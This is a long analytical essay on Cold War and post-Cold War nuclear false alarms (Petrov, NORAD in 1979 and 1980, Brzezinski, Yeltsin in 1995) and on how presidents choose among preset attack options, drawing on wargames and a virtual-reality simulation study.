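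Petrov believed that the United States would strike only on a huge scale, but American war plans had included small nuclear attacks since the 1970s. A better argument for doubting the warning was that planners meant these options mostly for a war or crisis already under way, and in September 1983 there wasn't one. Relations were terrible, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. But nowhere were the two countries in a confrontation likely to grow into nuclear war, according to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a history of that year's war scare. An attack with five missiles was therefore much harder to explain than it would have been during a war in Europe. An officer who remembered only the number of missiles from Petrov's story could dismiss a real limited attack during such a war.

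The rule also fails in the other direction. The exercise data that got into NORAD's computer in November 1979 showed a major Soviet strike. Anyone judging by size would have found it believable, because people who write exercises try to imagine a sensible enemy. The moon's echo in 1960 also looked like a massive attack, and only the question about Khrushchev counted against it. Judging warnings by plausibility therefore works well for catching crude faults but often misses realistic simulations.

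### Whose logic is it?

"To launch such an attack, one would have to be completely crazy," Petrov told the Sun Journal. Scholars of surprise attack have long worried about this kind of reasoning. O'Rourke, in *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, a review of two books, argues that deterrence theory makes the problem worse because it assumes a rational opponent who knows that attacking would be "crazy," so leaders tend to explain away signs that deterrence is failing.

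The objection is that people project their own logic onto an enemy who may have different aims, different information or a greater appetite for risk. Petrov's case supports this objection. He had never been abroad, and the army had taught him to read English but not to speak it, so that he could not talk to Westerners. He admitted to Libak that he had no way of judging American intentions. In the GBH interview he described a feeling that across the ocean were "people just like me" who probably did not want war, and he may have been right, though he had no evidence for it.

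Well-informed experts can make the same mistake. On September 19, 1962, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet military buildup in Cuba. They acknowledged that nuclear-capable missiles there would bring Moscow considerable military advantage, but judged the move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" (text reproduced by Alpha History). Less than a month later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. Sherman Kent, who led the board that drafted the estimate, defended its work in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Out of hundreds of reports from Cuba, only eight had pointed to possible strategic missiles, and none of the eight was available in time, according to *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense*. This is a fair defense of the analysts but a weaker defense of their method, because with so little evidence about the missiles, they had to rely mostly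 on their theory of Soviet behavior.

One reply from defenders of plausibility reasoning is that the argument from size does not depend on the enemy's values, because five warheads cannot destroy 1,400 silos, whoever fires them. This reply works if the silos are the target. But five warheads on Moscow might have killed the Soviet leadership, and an enemy who believed that nobody else could order retaliation might have thought that was enough.

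An officer also cannot judge a warning without some theory of the enemy. One who refuses to consider whether an attack makes sense will usually end up assuming the worst, which is also a theory. Betts (1982) recounts in *Surprise Attack* that Stalin assumed in 1941 that he could avert a German attack by avoiding provocation, and he was disastrously wrong. Soviet leaders made the opposite error in 1983, when they feared a surprise American strike that nobody was planning.

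A third reply is that people can learn about a particular enemy. Northridge describes a university professor who told an audience on December 5, 1941, that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would include a raid on Hawaii. He had no secret information, but he had lived in eastern Asia and had seen the Japanese army in action. This example is encouraging, but outcome bias is again a risk because nobody has counted the professors who predicted something else with equal confidence.

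### When to rely on it, and how an enemy could use it

Asking whether an attack would make sense reduces error most when a sensor fault causes the alarm, because the fault does not affect what an officer knows about politics. To that extent, the officer's judgment is a check independent of the sensor. It is less independent than it seems if the officer's idea of a sensible attack comes from the people who wrote the exercises.

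This test is also more useful for deciding whether to wait than for deciding what to believe. If five missiles really are on their way, a country with hundreds of its own can wait for them to land and still retaliate. The smaller the reported attack, the safer it usually is to wait, even if the officer has completely misjudged the enemy. With a large attack, a country that waits could lose most of its silo missiles, and the size of the attack gives no reason to doubt the alarm. An implausible attack can therefore be a good reason to hold fire, but a plausible one should never count as confirmation that the alarm is real. An intruder who inserted false data into a warning system would try to make the attack look sensible.

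An enemy planning a real attack could exploit the rule by starting with a few missiles aimed at radars and command posts, or by striking while its leader was abroad. It could also conduct so many harmless launches from one area that officers came to expect them, much as Tyler expected bombers from San Francisco. But the officers' disbelief would end with the first explosion, and the other side could still retaliate from its submarines at sea unless those few missiles had destroyed its ability to respond.

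## Officials woken by false warnings: Brzezinski in 1979 and Yeltsin in 1995

Stanislav Petrov knew his satellites well enough to doubt their warning. But an official woken by a telephone call usually knows little about the equipment, has no screen to look at, and has to rely on what an aide or duty officer tells him. Two famous examples are Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Popular accounts say each was minutes away from nuclear war, but important parts of both stories are doubtful.

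### A simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had planned a test of new warning software that month. The test simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system and sent out hundreds of artificial launch messages.

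Nobody has fully explained how the simulation got from the test computer to the live displays. The first press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display" while engineers were using it to test NORAD's computers. A NORAD review board, set up much like an aircraft accident inquiry, spent four months investigating, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force had accepted the new computers two months before the false alarm, although GAO had warned of serious problems with them.

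Defense Secretary Brown wrote the fullest official account for Carter, and Odom (1979) forwarded it in *NORAD False Alarm* twelve days after the event. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the data were false, so they started the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who also received data directly from some of the sensors, noticed things that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

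The sources disagree about what NORAD itself concluded. The headline of the Archive's 2020 posting says that after eight minutes NORAD decided an "attack was underway." The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that after eight minutes NORAD was confident there was no attack, and that the test data had reached the live system for only three minutes. The second version is much more likely, because it fits Brown's account and NORAD would hardly have declared an attack two minutes after the conference had dismissed one. The simulation was realistic enough to set off the procedures, but it probably did not convince the officers for long.

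Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews were on heightened alert. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that both the bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

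Brown's version deserves more weight because he wrote within days and was specific, though he also had an interest in reassuring the president. According to notes in *National Security Policy*, a document collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and could not tell from it what had happened. Carter wrote on his copy that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately."

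### Brzezinski's three calls

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's national security staff and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, told the best-known story about that alarm in a 1996 memoir. He had heard it from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive quotes his account.

At three in the morning, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, telephoned to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he rang Carter. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he asked Odom to make sure that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called again to report 2,200 missiles, an all-out attack. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone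 would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches.

Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes that someone had put into the computer, which points to November 1979, but the rest of the story fits that date badly. Scott Sagan's history of these incidents puts the false attack at 8:50 in the morning, when nobody would have had to wake Brzezinski. Officials told *The New York Times* afterwards that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify senior people. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain that the world could come to "the brink of a precipice" without the president's knowledge. In 2012 the Archive suspected that officials had hidden the call to Brzezinski from reporters, but they had nothing to hide if the call came on another night.

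June 3, 1980 is a better match than November 1979. That alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. Odom listened to the conference and wrote in a note, quoted in the National Security Archive's 2020 posting, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." Bomber crews started their engines that night but, by Brown's account, did not in November. The number 2,200 also looks right, because the faulty chip replaced zeros with twos and 2,200 contains only those digits.

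Kimball revised his article in March 2020, after the Archive released the new documents, and moved Brzezinski's call to June 3. But he still blamed the attack simulation that caused the November alarm, so his revision confuses the two alarms in a new way.

Dating the call to June also raises problems. The chip could not have turned zeros into 250. Odom usually joined these calls when a threat assessment conference began, which on June 3 was nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. It would have been strange to tell Brzezinski about an all-out attack then. Odom may have heard earlier that night by some other route, or Brzezinski or Gates may have embellished the story over sixteen years. Most likely, the call did happen in June, and its cause was later confused with that of the better-known alarm in November. The story still illustrates how an intelligent official with no warning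 experience might react, but it is poor evidence for the exact order of events.

### Odom on the line

Odom's own notes are more reliable because he wrote them within a day. They also show someone in the White House slowly gaining experience.

On the afternoon of June 21, 1978, Odom joined a threat assessment conference that ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer mistake in one radar's system. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) explained that an attack had been very unlikely from the start, because the radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and other sensors should have reported a real attack first. He knew this sequence, so he did not need to guess at Soviet intentions. He also mentioned that this was the third such call of the year. Barrett and colleagues counted no more than two in any year from 1977 to 1983, so their estimate of how often serious false alarms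 occurred may be too low.

The same radar reported another track with "high confidence" in the late summer of 1979. It had detected a real object, a piece of space debris falling out of orbit. A few weeks later, on October 3, Odom heard NORAD repeat "high confidence" about the missile that the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had reported off the coast. He told Brzezinski that it was "very chilling" to listen to this and "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

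He does not seem to have used them. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call, but he held off until the lack of a second radar report and the passing minutes showed that the warning was false. The missile would have landed in open sea and destroyed nothing, which was another reason for doubt, but Odom's memo doesn't mention it. A man who had recently seen "high confidence" turn out to mean debris was still frightened by the phrase, which suggests how much harder the judgment would have been for someone hearing it for the first time.

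### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told more than 30 countries, including Russia, about the launch. According to accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather, and it never reached the Russian radar operators.

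The operators detected a single rocket whose path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Russian officers had studied a launch like this as a possible way of blinding their radars before the main attack. Unlike the missiles shown on the screens in 1979, the rocket in 1995 was real and the radar was working, so a second sensor could only have confirmed the launch. The Russian government already had the information that would have explained it, but that information had not reached the people who needed it.

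The rocket's path settled the question because it led away from Russia, toward the Norwegian Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Two years later, an officer told the newspaper *Izvestia* that for this reason the situation had "required no extraordinary actions on our part."

Yeltsin gave the public a more dramatic account. Two days after the launch, the *Financial Times* quoted him as saying he had used "for the first time" the black case that a Russian president keeps with him for ordering a nuclear strike. He said he had immediately contacted the defense minister and the generals, and "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end." Later writers added to his account. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's officers had apparently told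 him he had to launch, and that he had concluded his radars were wrong. The radars were right, so if Yeltsin did reason that way, his decision was safe but based on a mistake.

Pavel Podvig, who also doubts that Petrov prevented a war, thinks it "highly unlikely" that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all, and that it probably got only as far as the command center of the early-warning forces. He says people who knew how the system worked told him, then and later, that the incident was not serious. He finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase for Yeltsin the next day. They had a motive to do so because the war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak. Within two days of the launch, a reporter for *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin was reminding the West of his nuclear weapons. The early-warning forces were also resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces,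 and a dramatic alarm made them look useful.

Not everyone who knew the system agrees with Podvig. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically passed the alert up to the briefcase. *The Washington Post* reported in 1998 that all three of Russia's nuclear briefcases had received it. Podvig relies on his knowledge of the procedures and on conversations with insiders, and a motive for staging a scene does not prove that anyone staged it. But the same motives make Yeltsin a weak witness for his own version. Both versions could be partly true if the briefcase received an automatic signal and Yeltsin did nothing important with it. Sokov himself says that the alert level returned to normal within minutes and that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews.

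Podvig's stronger point is that the Russian system is not designed to fire in response to a single missile. He also says, as he argued in Petrov's case, that the leadership would wait for nuclear explosions before firing. He rates the danger at three out of ten. By Yeltsin's own account, he spent the minutes talking to his generals and watching a track that other people had to interpret for him, and if the scene was staged, he made no judgment that day.

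### Whether waiting did the work

If Gates is right, Brzezinski's intuition was that the attack was real and the United States had to strike back. The alarm did not end because of anything he knew, and the same is true of the alarms involving Odom in October 1979 and Yeltsin in 1995. These cases are not enough to conclude that an official should distrust his intuition and wait for confirmation.

Before acting, Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the attack, and Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. The higher number must have seemed like stronger evidence. But in either of the alarms behind the story, it would have come from the same false data as the first number, so it should not have changed the estimated odds of an attack. Only the third call contained independent information, which was that sensors had detected nothing. An official who asks whether an attack is confirmed may therefore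 get a yes based on the same false data, and would do better to ask which sensors have detected the missiles themselves.

Waiting also helped because the crews used the time well. In November 1979 the officers at the command posts spotted inconsistencies within a minute because they knew what the different displays should show if missiles were really in the air. The crews' quick, practiced recognition, rather than the official's, did much to expose the false warning. An official helped by leaving them alone for a few minutes and taking no drastic step. If no competent crew had been watching the sensors, waiting would have used up his time to decide without giving him any new information.

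The minute that supposedly separated Brzezinski from disaster is less alarming than it sounds. If the third call had come late, he would have woken Carter. Kimball says Brzezinski planned to recommend immediate retaliation, but the decision would still have been Carter's, and the procedures called for a conference that included NORAD. Carter might have decided badly with so little time, but he would at least have had a chance to hear that the sensors had detected no attack.

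A more serious difficulty is that waiting is bound to look wise when every alarm is false. On October 3 the duty officer could let the predicted time of impact pass because the missile, if there was one, would have fallen in the sea. In a real attack, officials who waited this way would learn that the warning was true only when the warheads exploded. With thousands of missiles reported, a country that waited could lose most of its silo missiles and perhaps its government.

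The case for waiting through a large attack therefore has to rest on which weapons would survive it. Wright argued in 2015 that if a Russian strike destroyed all 450 American silo missiles, about 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines. If those submarines could still receive orders, a president could wait and still be able to retaliate, even if he was certain that the attack was real. This is a good argument, but it comes from counting weapons, and nobody could have learned it from a false alarm.

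An official also needs a reason to wait. Wright thinks people were skeptical from the start in November 1979 because tension between Washington and Moscow was low. Within two months the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and an official who received the same report then would have had less reason to doubt it. A decision to wait is therefore safer if he has made it a rule beforehand than if it depends on how tense relations are that night.

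### What one night can teach

If Brzezinski's night went much as Gates described it, he learned the valuable lessons that a report of 2,200 missiles can be completely false, that the number can grow without the evidence improving, and that his own certainty was unreliable. He also got this feedback within minutes, faster than most people learn whether a big decision was right.

One night is still a single case, and people who lived through the same alarms drew opposite conclusions, because each could fit the events to what he already thought. Brown told Carter that the events of November offered "considerable reassurance," because people had overruled a computer's mistake. Odom, disturbed by the October call, used it as background for a paper on the nuclear war plan, and that autumn he argued for dropping launch under attack, an option Brown supported. Brezhnev wanted such errors ruled out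 completely, but Odom dismissed his letter as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*.

By June 1980 Odom had more experience of serious alarms than most people who ever advise a president. His notes show he was on at least four conferences in two years, and each time he soon found out what had caused the alarm. After the June alarms, he urged an outside investigation in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* because he did not think the military could be left to review the problem alone. He also wanted forces that could survive an attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD." He had learned useful things about how alarms behave and how far to trust them, but had no practice in choosing a response to a real one.

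The alarms influenced policy for a while. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*, they deepened the administration's worry about its command and warning systems. On June 30, 1980, Carter signed a directive on keeping the government running through an attack, and on July 25 he signed one on the use of nuclear weapons. After losing the November election, he approved a last revision of national strategy on January 15, 1981, five days before he and Brzezinski left office. Launch under attack stayed in the war plan.

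An American president can normally serve eight years at most, and advisers often leave sooner. No alarm in 1979 or 1980 reached the stage of a conference with the president. Most presidents will therefore never face such an alarm, and one who does will probably have left office before the next serious one. Even if he is still in office, the next alarm may have a different cause. Someone who had learned from 1979 to ask whether the sensors had detected anything would have been told in 1995 that they had.

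Successors have to learn from records and stories, which can be unavailable or unreliable. The government did not clear Brown's explanation of the November alarm for release until 2013. Gates's version, in print since 1996, seems to combine the night of one alarm with the cause of another. A new president who read Pry on the Norwegian rocket would expect to face a choice about nuclear war within minutes, but one who read Podvig would expect the warning officers to resolve such an alarm before anyone woke him.

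Changes to equipment outlast people's memory of why they were needed. Hart and Goldwater reported that by late September 1980 NORAD had begun testing its software at a separate site with no electrical connection to the live system in Cheyenne Mountain. This made the mistake of November 1979 much harder to repeat, whether or not the next president had heard of it, but it did not help him with a different kind of alarm.

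## Preset attack options and briefing scripts

A president who decided to strike back during an attack could choose from *attack options*, which are nuclear strikes planned in advance. Military planners have picked the targets and matched weapons to them. The idea is that careful work by experts over months or years can make up for the judgment that a president has had no chance to develop.

A plan can also limit the choices a leader thinks are available. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report, describes a memo on the atomic bomb that Harry Truman read in April 1945, shortly after becoming president. In it, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, took for granted that the United States would use the weapon and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." Truman could have stopped the bombing, and he later insisted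 that the final decision had been his. But the memo described a plan already under way and gave him no alternatives. He had more than three months to ask for some, whereas a president facing a missile warning would have minutes.

### How planners fill the black book

President Eisenhower approved the first unified American nuclear war plan in 1960. Today the planning starts with written guidance from the president. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, summed up this guidance to Knight-Boyle as "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn those aims into detailed instructions. Planners then select targets and choose weapons for them based on range, accuracy and explosive power. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict.

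Some of this is arithmetic that nobody would want to do during an alarm. In the 1960s, according to a memo in the National Security Archive, the Air Force expected some of its Minuteman missiles to fail, so it assigned an average of 1.67 of them to each target. There were about 600 urgent targets, such as Soviet missile sites and bomber bases, which required

600 × 1.67 ≈ 1,000 missiles.

The planners keep revising the options. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike on Russian missile silos. If Russia dismantled silos or built new ones, the planners would update the target list to match.

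The finished options go into the "black book," which a military aide carries near the president at all times in a 40-pound briefcase known as the "football." The book used to contain a heavy set of war plans, but the military cut it down to a simpler list after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. A former aide to President Clinton compared the new version to a "Denny's breakfast menu."

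### From the briefing to the launch order

During a warning, the president would first join an emergency conference, where officials would explain what the sensors had detected. If the president wanted to discuss nuclear strikes, the duty officer at the Pentagon's command center would start a more formal call, the *nuclear decision conference*. The head of Strategic Command would probably present the options.

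Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said in a talk that the commander might have only 30 seconds to brief the president on the threat and the possible responses. The president would then have between 30 seconds and 12 minutes to choose. According to Abolition Forum's *Risks Arising from Peacetime Nuclear Operations*, Blair called this "the enactment of a prepared script" and did not think it counted as deliberation.

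To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit." The code proves who is speaking, but it does not unlock any weapons. The command center then sends the missile crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes the crews need. Knight-Boyle estimates that this could take one minute.

The crews check the message against codes they keep in a locked safe. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles. Only two crews have to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. Silo missiles could launch within about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles within about 15 minutes.

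Russia's briefcase, the *Cheget*, seems to work differently. Specialists usually describe it as a communications terminal that links the president to the military's General Staff. It alerts him to a possible attack, as Boris Yeltsin said it did in 1995, and lets him authorize a response. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff have briefcases too. Russia has not disclosed the attack options its president would have, so most of the evidence about preset options is American.

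### What planners can and cannot decide in advance

A president who chooses a preset option accepts decisions about the targets and the size of the strike that other people made long before. Some options, such as launch under attack, were also designed for quick use. But planners cannot know in advance whether a particular warning will be true, who will have fired the missiles, or whether it would be better to wait. The president has to decide these questions during the alarm, and they are the ones experience would help with most.

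The president does not have to choose a preset option. He can wait, or ask officers to plan a new strike, which they call *adaptive planning*. People who have done this planning told Knight-Boyle that a strike with a few weapons can be ready fairly quickly, but that a crisis would not leave time to plan one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives. Lawyers and several planning teams would still have to review it.

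Kehler sometimes had his staff practice on situations outside any plan. The attacks of September 11, 2001, had made an impression on him, and he partly blamed them on "a comfort in planning for things that we thought were going to happen." His exercises probably made the staff more adaptable, but a president facing a large attack would have little use for that skill, because planning a new large strike takes too long.

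### The case for a short list

The best argument for preset options is that choosing from a short list does not require skilled intuition. The fire commanders Gary Klein studied had to recognize a situation before they could think of what to do, whereas a president only has to understand a few strikes that planners have already worked out. The planners do this work before any alert, so they have time to argue and correct mistakes. The options are also supposed to serve aims that the president approved in advance, although a new president can keep a predecessor's guidance.

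A president who made up a strike during an attack would almost certainly do worse than one who chose a preset option. He might pick targets that the available missiles could not reach or destroy, or kill far more civilians than he intended. Planning is a good substitute for experience on technical questions like these because engineers can test missiles and measure their accuracy.

But the planners have never seen a nuclear war either. They cannot test how an enemy would react to their options, however calmly they discuss them. In the early 1970s Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, suggested answering a Soviet attack with 200 to 300 missiles aimed at military targets away from cities, hoping to avoid escalation. The National Security Archive questions whether such a strike could have limited the war. That doubt seems reasonable, but neither supporters nor skeptics of the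 idea can cite a real case.

The deliberation behind preset attack options has not always been careful. A study for the Carter administration found that the targets for American silo missiles had not been chosen to meet "any specific objective." It also warned that hitting those targets would kill so many people that the Soviet Union would probably retaliate against American cities. A president could not have told from the list of options how little thought had gone into it.

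### How a list affects the choice

The way a choice is presented, called its *choice architecture*, often affects what people choose. Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023) note in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* that research on choice architecture has already improved policy in personal finance and public health.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, worked with colleagues to test what marketers call the *decoy effect*, in which adding a worse product makes another look like a good deal. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. In the original version of the question, people could accept or reject a single strike. When the researchers instead offered no strike, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, more people chose to kill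 100,000, including some who would otherwise have rejected a strike, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic, Post and three others, argues that leaders may be open to the same influences as shoppers.

In a survey experiment by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, some people saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that such people want to hold back but, when shown only strikes, don't think of rejecting the whole list.

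Another possible explanation is that people taking a survey assume they have to tick one of the boxes, whereas a president should know that he can refuse them all. The Iran question also concerned an American first strike and had no countdown. The experiments therefore show that a list can change people's choices, but not how often it would change a president's.

The wording of the black book is secret, so the public cannot check how well it presents the option of waiting. George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, raises this problem in *“A House of Dynamite” Shows Why No Leader Should Have a Nuclear Trigger* (2025), a review of a film about a missile attack. In the film, an officer tells the president that his options are basically "rare, medium, and well done." Perkovich thinks the best choice would be no immediate nuclear response, and worries that a real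 president would have to bring it up himself. The film is not evidence of what the book contains, but he is right that a president cannot count on anyone else to suggest waiting.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" listed on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. This layout would also influence presidents, since no way of presenting the choice is completely neutral. But if the layout has to favor something, it should favor a choice the president can change later. Adding these options would reveal little to an enemy, because American officials already say publicly that a president can wait.

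### Odom, Blair and the defenders of prompt options

Launch under attack entered the war plan on October 1, 1979, according to the National Security Archive. Two days later, after the false warning from Oregon, William Odom urged the White House to have it cancelled. He doubted the warning system, and he also noticed that the option could interfere with a larger follow-up strike. If the president ordered that strike a few minutes after firing the silo missiles, the first explosions over the Soviet Union could destroy many of the warheads arriving behind them, an effect planners call *fratricide*.

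Odom also complained that "little thought" had gone into the choice of targets. This is a serious flaw, because the main advantage of preset options is supposed to be that they have been thought through. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

Pentagon analysts had raised a different objection in 1978. For launch under attack to work, they wrote, presidents and their possible successors would need to be "thoroughly familiar with the attack assessment systems." So the list of preset options did not remove the need for expertise, because the president still had to judge the warning. The analysts accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but thought that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

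Blair said that this system tends to "jam" the president. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), he called for changes to keep presidents from being pushed into hasty retaliation. He attributed the pressure to the procedure as much as to any adviser, because everything follows checklists and the briefing leads straight to a choice among strikes while there is still time to fire the silo missiles. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina went further in a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, writing that American policy drives the president "invariably" toward launching under attack.

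"Invariably" is too strong, since no president has been in this position. Defenders also point out that a president can wait and retaliate with the weapons that survive. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) likewise distinguishes the ability to launch on warning from a policy of doing so, which critics allege exists in practice.

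Those who defend keeping the option to launch under attack argue mainly, as Harold Brown did, that it would deter an attack on the silos. His Pentagon described the option as an interim measure and did not treat it as a substitute for better-protected missiles. In 1975, RAND's analysts had similarly wanted the United States to be able to launch under attack, but did not think that saving the silo missiles was important enough to require a president to do it.

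This position is coherent and rebuts the charge that the option makes no sense, but it does not address Blair's argument. The option deters an enemy only if officers are ready to carry it out, and the same readiness would pressure a president during a false alarm. A president who first sees the option on a list of strikes may not realize that its main purpose is to worry the enemy.

There was also some doubt that the prompt option would work. In 1981 the Pentagon examined a scenario in which 3.5 minutes would pass between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and strikes on the American command system. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order. The Reagan administration then pushed for improvements. But the example shows that an attack fast enough to put a president under the most pressure could also leave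 too little time to use the prompt option.

### A virtual-reality test of the decision

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit to see how people would handle the decision. They ran it between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations.

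In *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, Borger (2021) describes trying a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear alert for *The Guardian*. When he put on the headset, he was at the president's desk. A siren went off, and an officer led him down to a bunker. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at American silos, and that about two million Americans would die, while another voice told him about the helicopters coming to evacuate him. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic. It took him a few minutes to remember that he was the president and could have the siren turned off.

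He had less than 13 minutes to decide, according to the clock on the table. A military aide laid out three options, all nuclear strikes. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians, and the largest 30 to 45 million. A general warned him that if he did not decide before the clock reached zero, the country would lose "our entire ICBM force," meaning its silo-based missiles.

In the warning, the general assumed that the attack was real and that losing the silo missiles mattered most. The listener could not check the first assumption in the time available. The general could have said just as truthfully that American submarines could still retaliate the next day, which would have made waiting sound much less like a defeat.

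Borger asked whether hackers could have faked the attack, and his aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real. But Kütt said in December 2021 that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three strikes. Riles puts the proportion who launched at two-thirds in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a later podcast interview with Weiner. Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to get it over with.

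In an abstract published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt concluded that their results cast doubt on how far any president would behave like a rational decision-maker. The proportion of participants who launched cannot establish this by itself, because someone could launch after weighing the consequences carefully. How participants reached their decisions is better evidence. The data set *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of what the participants did and of interviews with them afterwards.

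The simulation is good evidence that a short list of options and a countdown can make intelligent people feel trapped, but weaker evidence about how many presidents would launch. Its designers chose the siren, the missing adviser and the three strikes, and a different script might have led to different choices. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, provided part of the funding. The participants also knew that nobody would die, which may have made launching easier.

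### Senior officials who held back

Real officials have been more cautious in exercises. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 American wargames played by senior political and military leaders between 1958 and 1972. He found that the players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better.

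Ludvik (2019) reports in *Article Review 120* that players mentioned deterrence in 12 games, the limited practical value of nuclear weapons in nine, and reputation in eight. They seldom mentioned ethics. They also showed more restraint than Stanford undergraduates did in similar games in the 1960s, so it would be risky to predict a president's behavior from that of students wearing headsets.

Ludvik finds the study valuable but thinks about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons are debatable. He also points out that restraint is not very surprising in some of the scenarios. For a game about a crisis in Poland, for example, the descriptions do not make clear whether the players had any strong reason to use nuclear weapons. Like the virtual-reality study, the games had no real consequences, but they could feel lifelike. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton,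 a Pentagon official, remarked on how realistic the games he had played a few months earlier now seemed.

Participants in the two studies faced different decisions, so the results do not contradict each other. Pauly's officials could discuss whether to bring nuclear weapons into a crisis. Weiner and Kütt's participants were shown three strike options and had to respond within minutes to an attack that seemed to be on its way. The wargames are better evidence of how leaders might decide on a first strike, while the simulation is better evidence of how they might respond to an alarm. A fairer comparison would give senior officials the same 15-minute warning and list "wait" as an option for half of them.

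Presidents have hardly practiced. Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. Others occasionally discussed the options with aides around a table, but more often sent someone in their place. According to Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a new president does get a nuclear briefing, which covers his sole authority to order a launch and the fact that he can't take an order back. Blair, by contrast, practiced launching on warning about a hundred times in his two years as a Minuteman officer, though his job was only to carry out the order.

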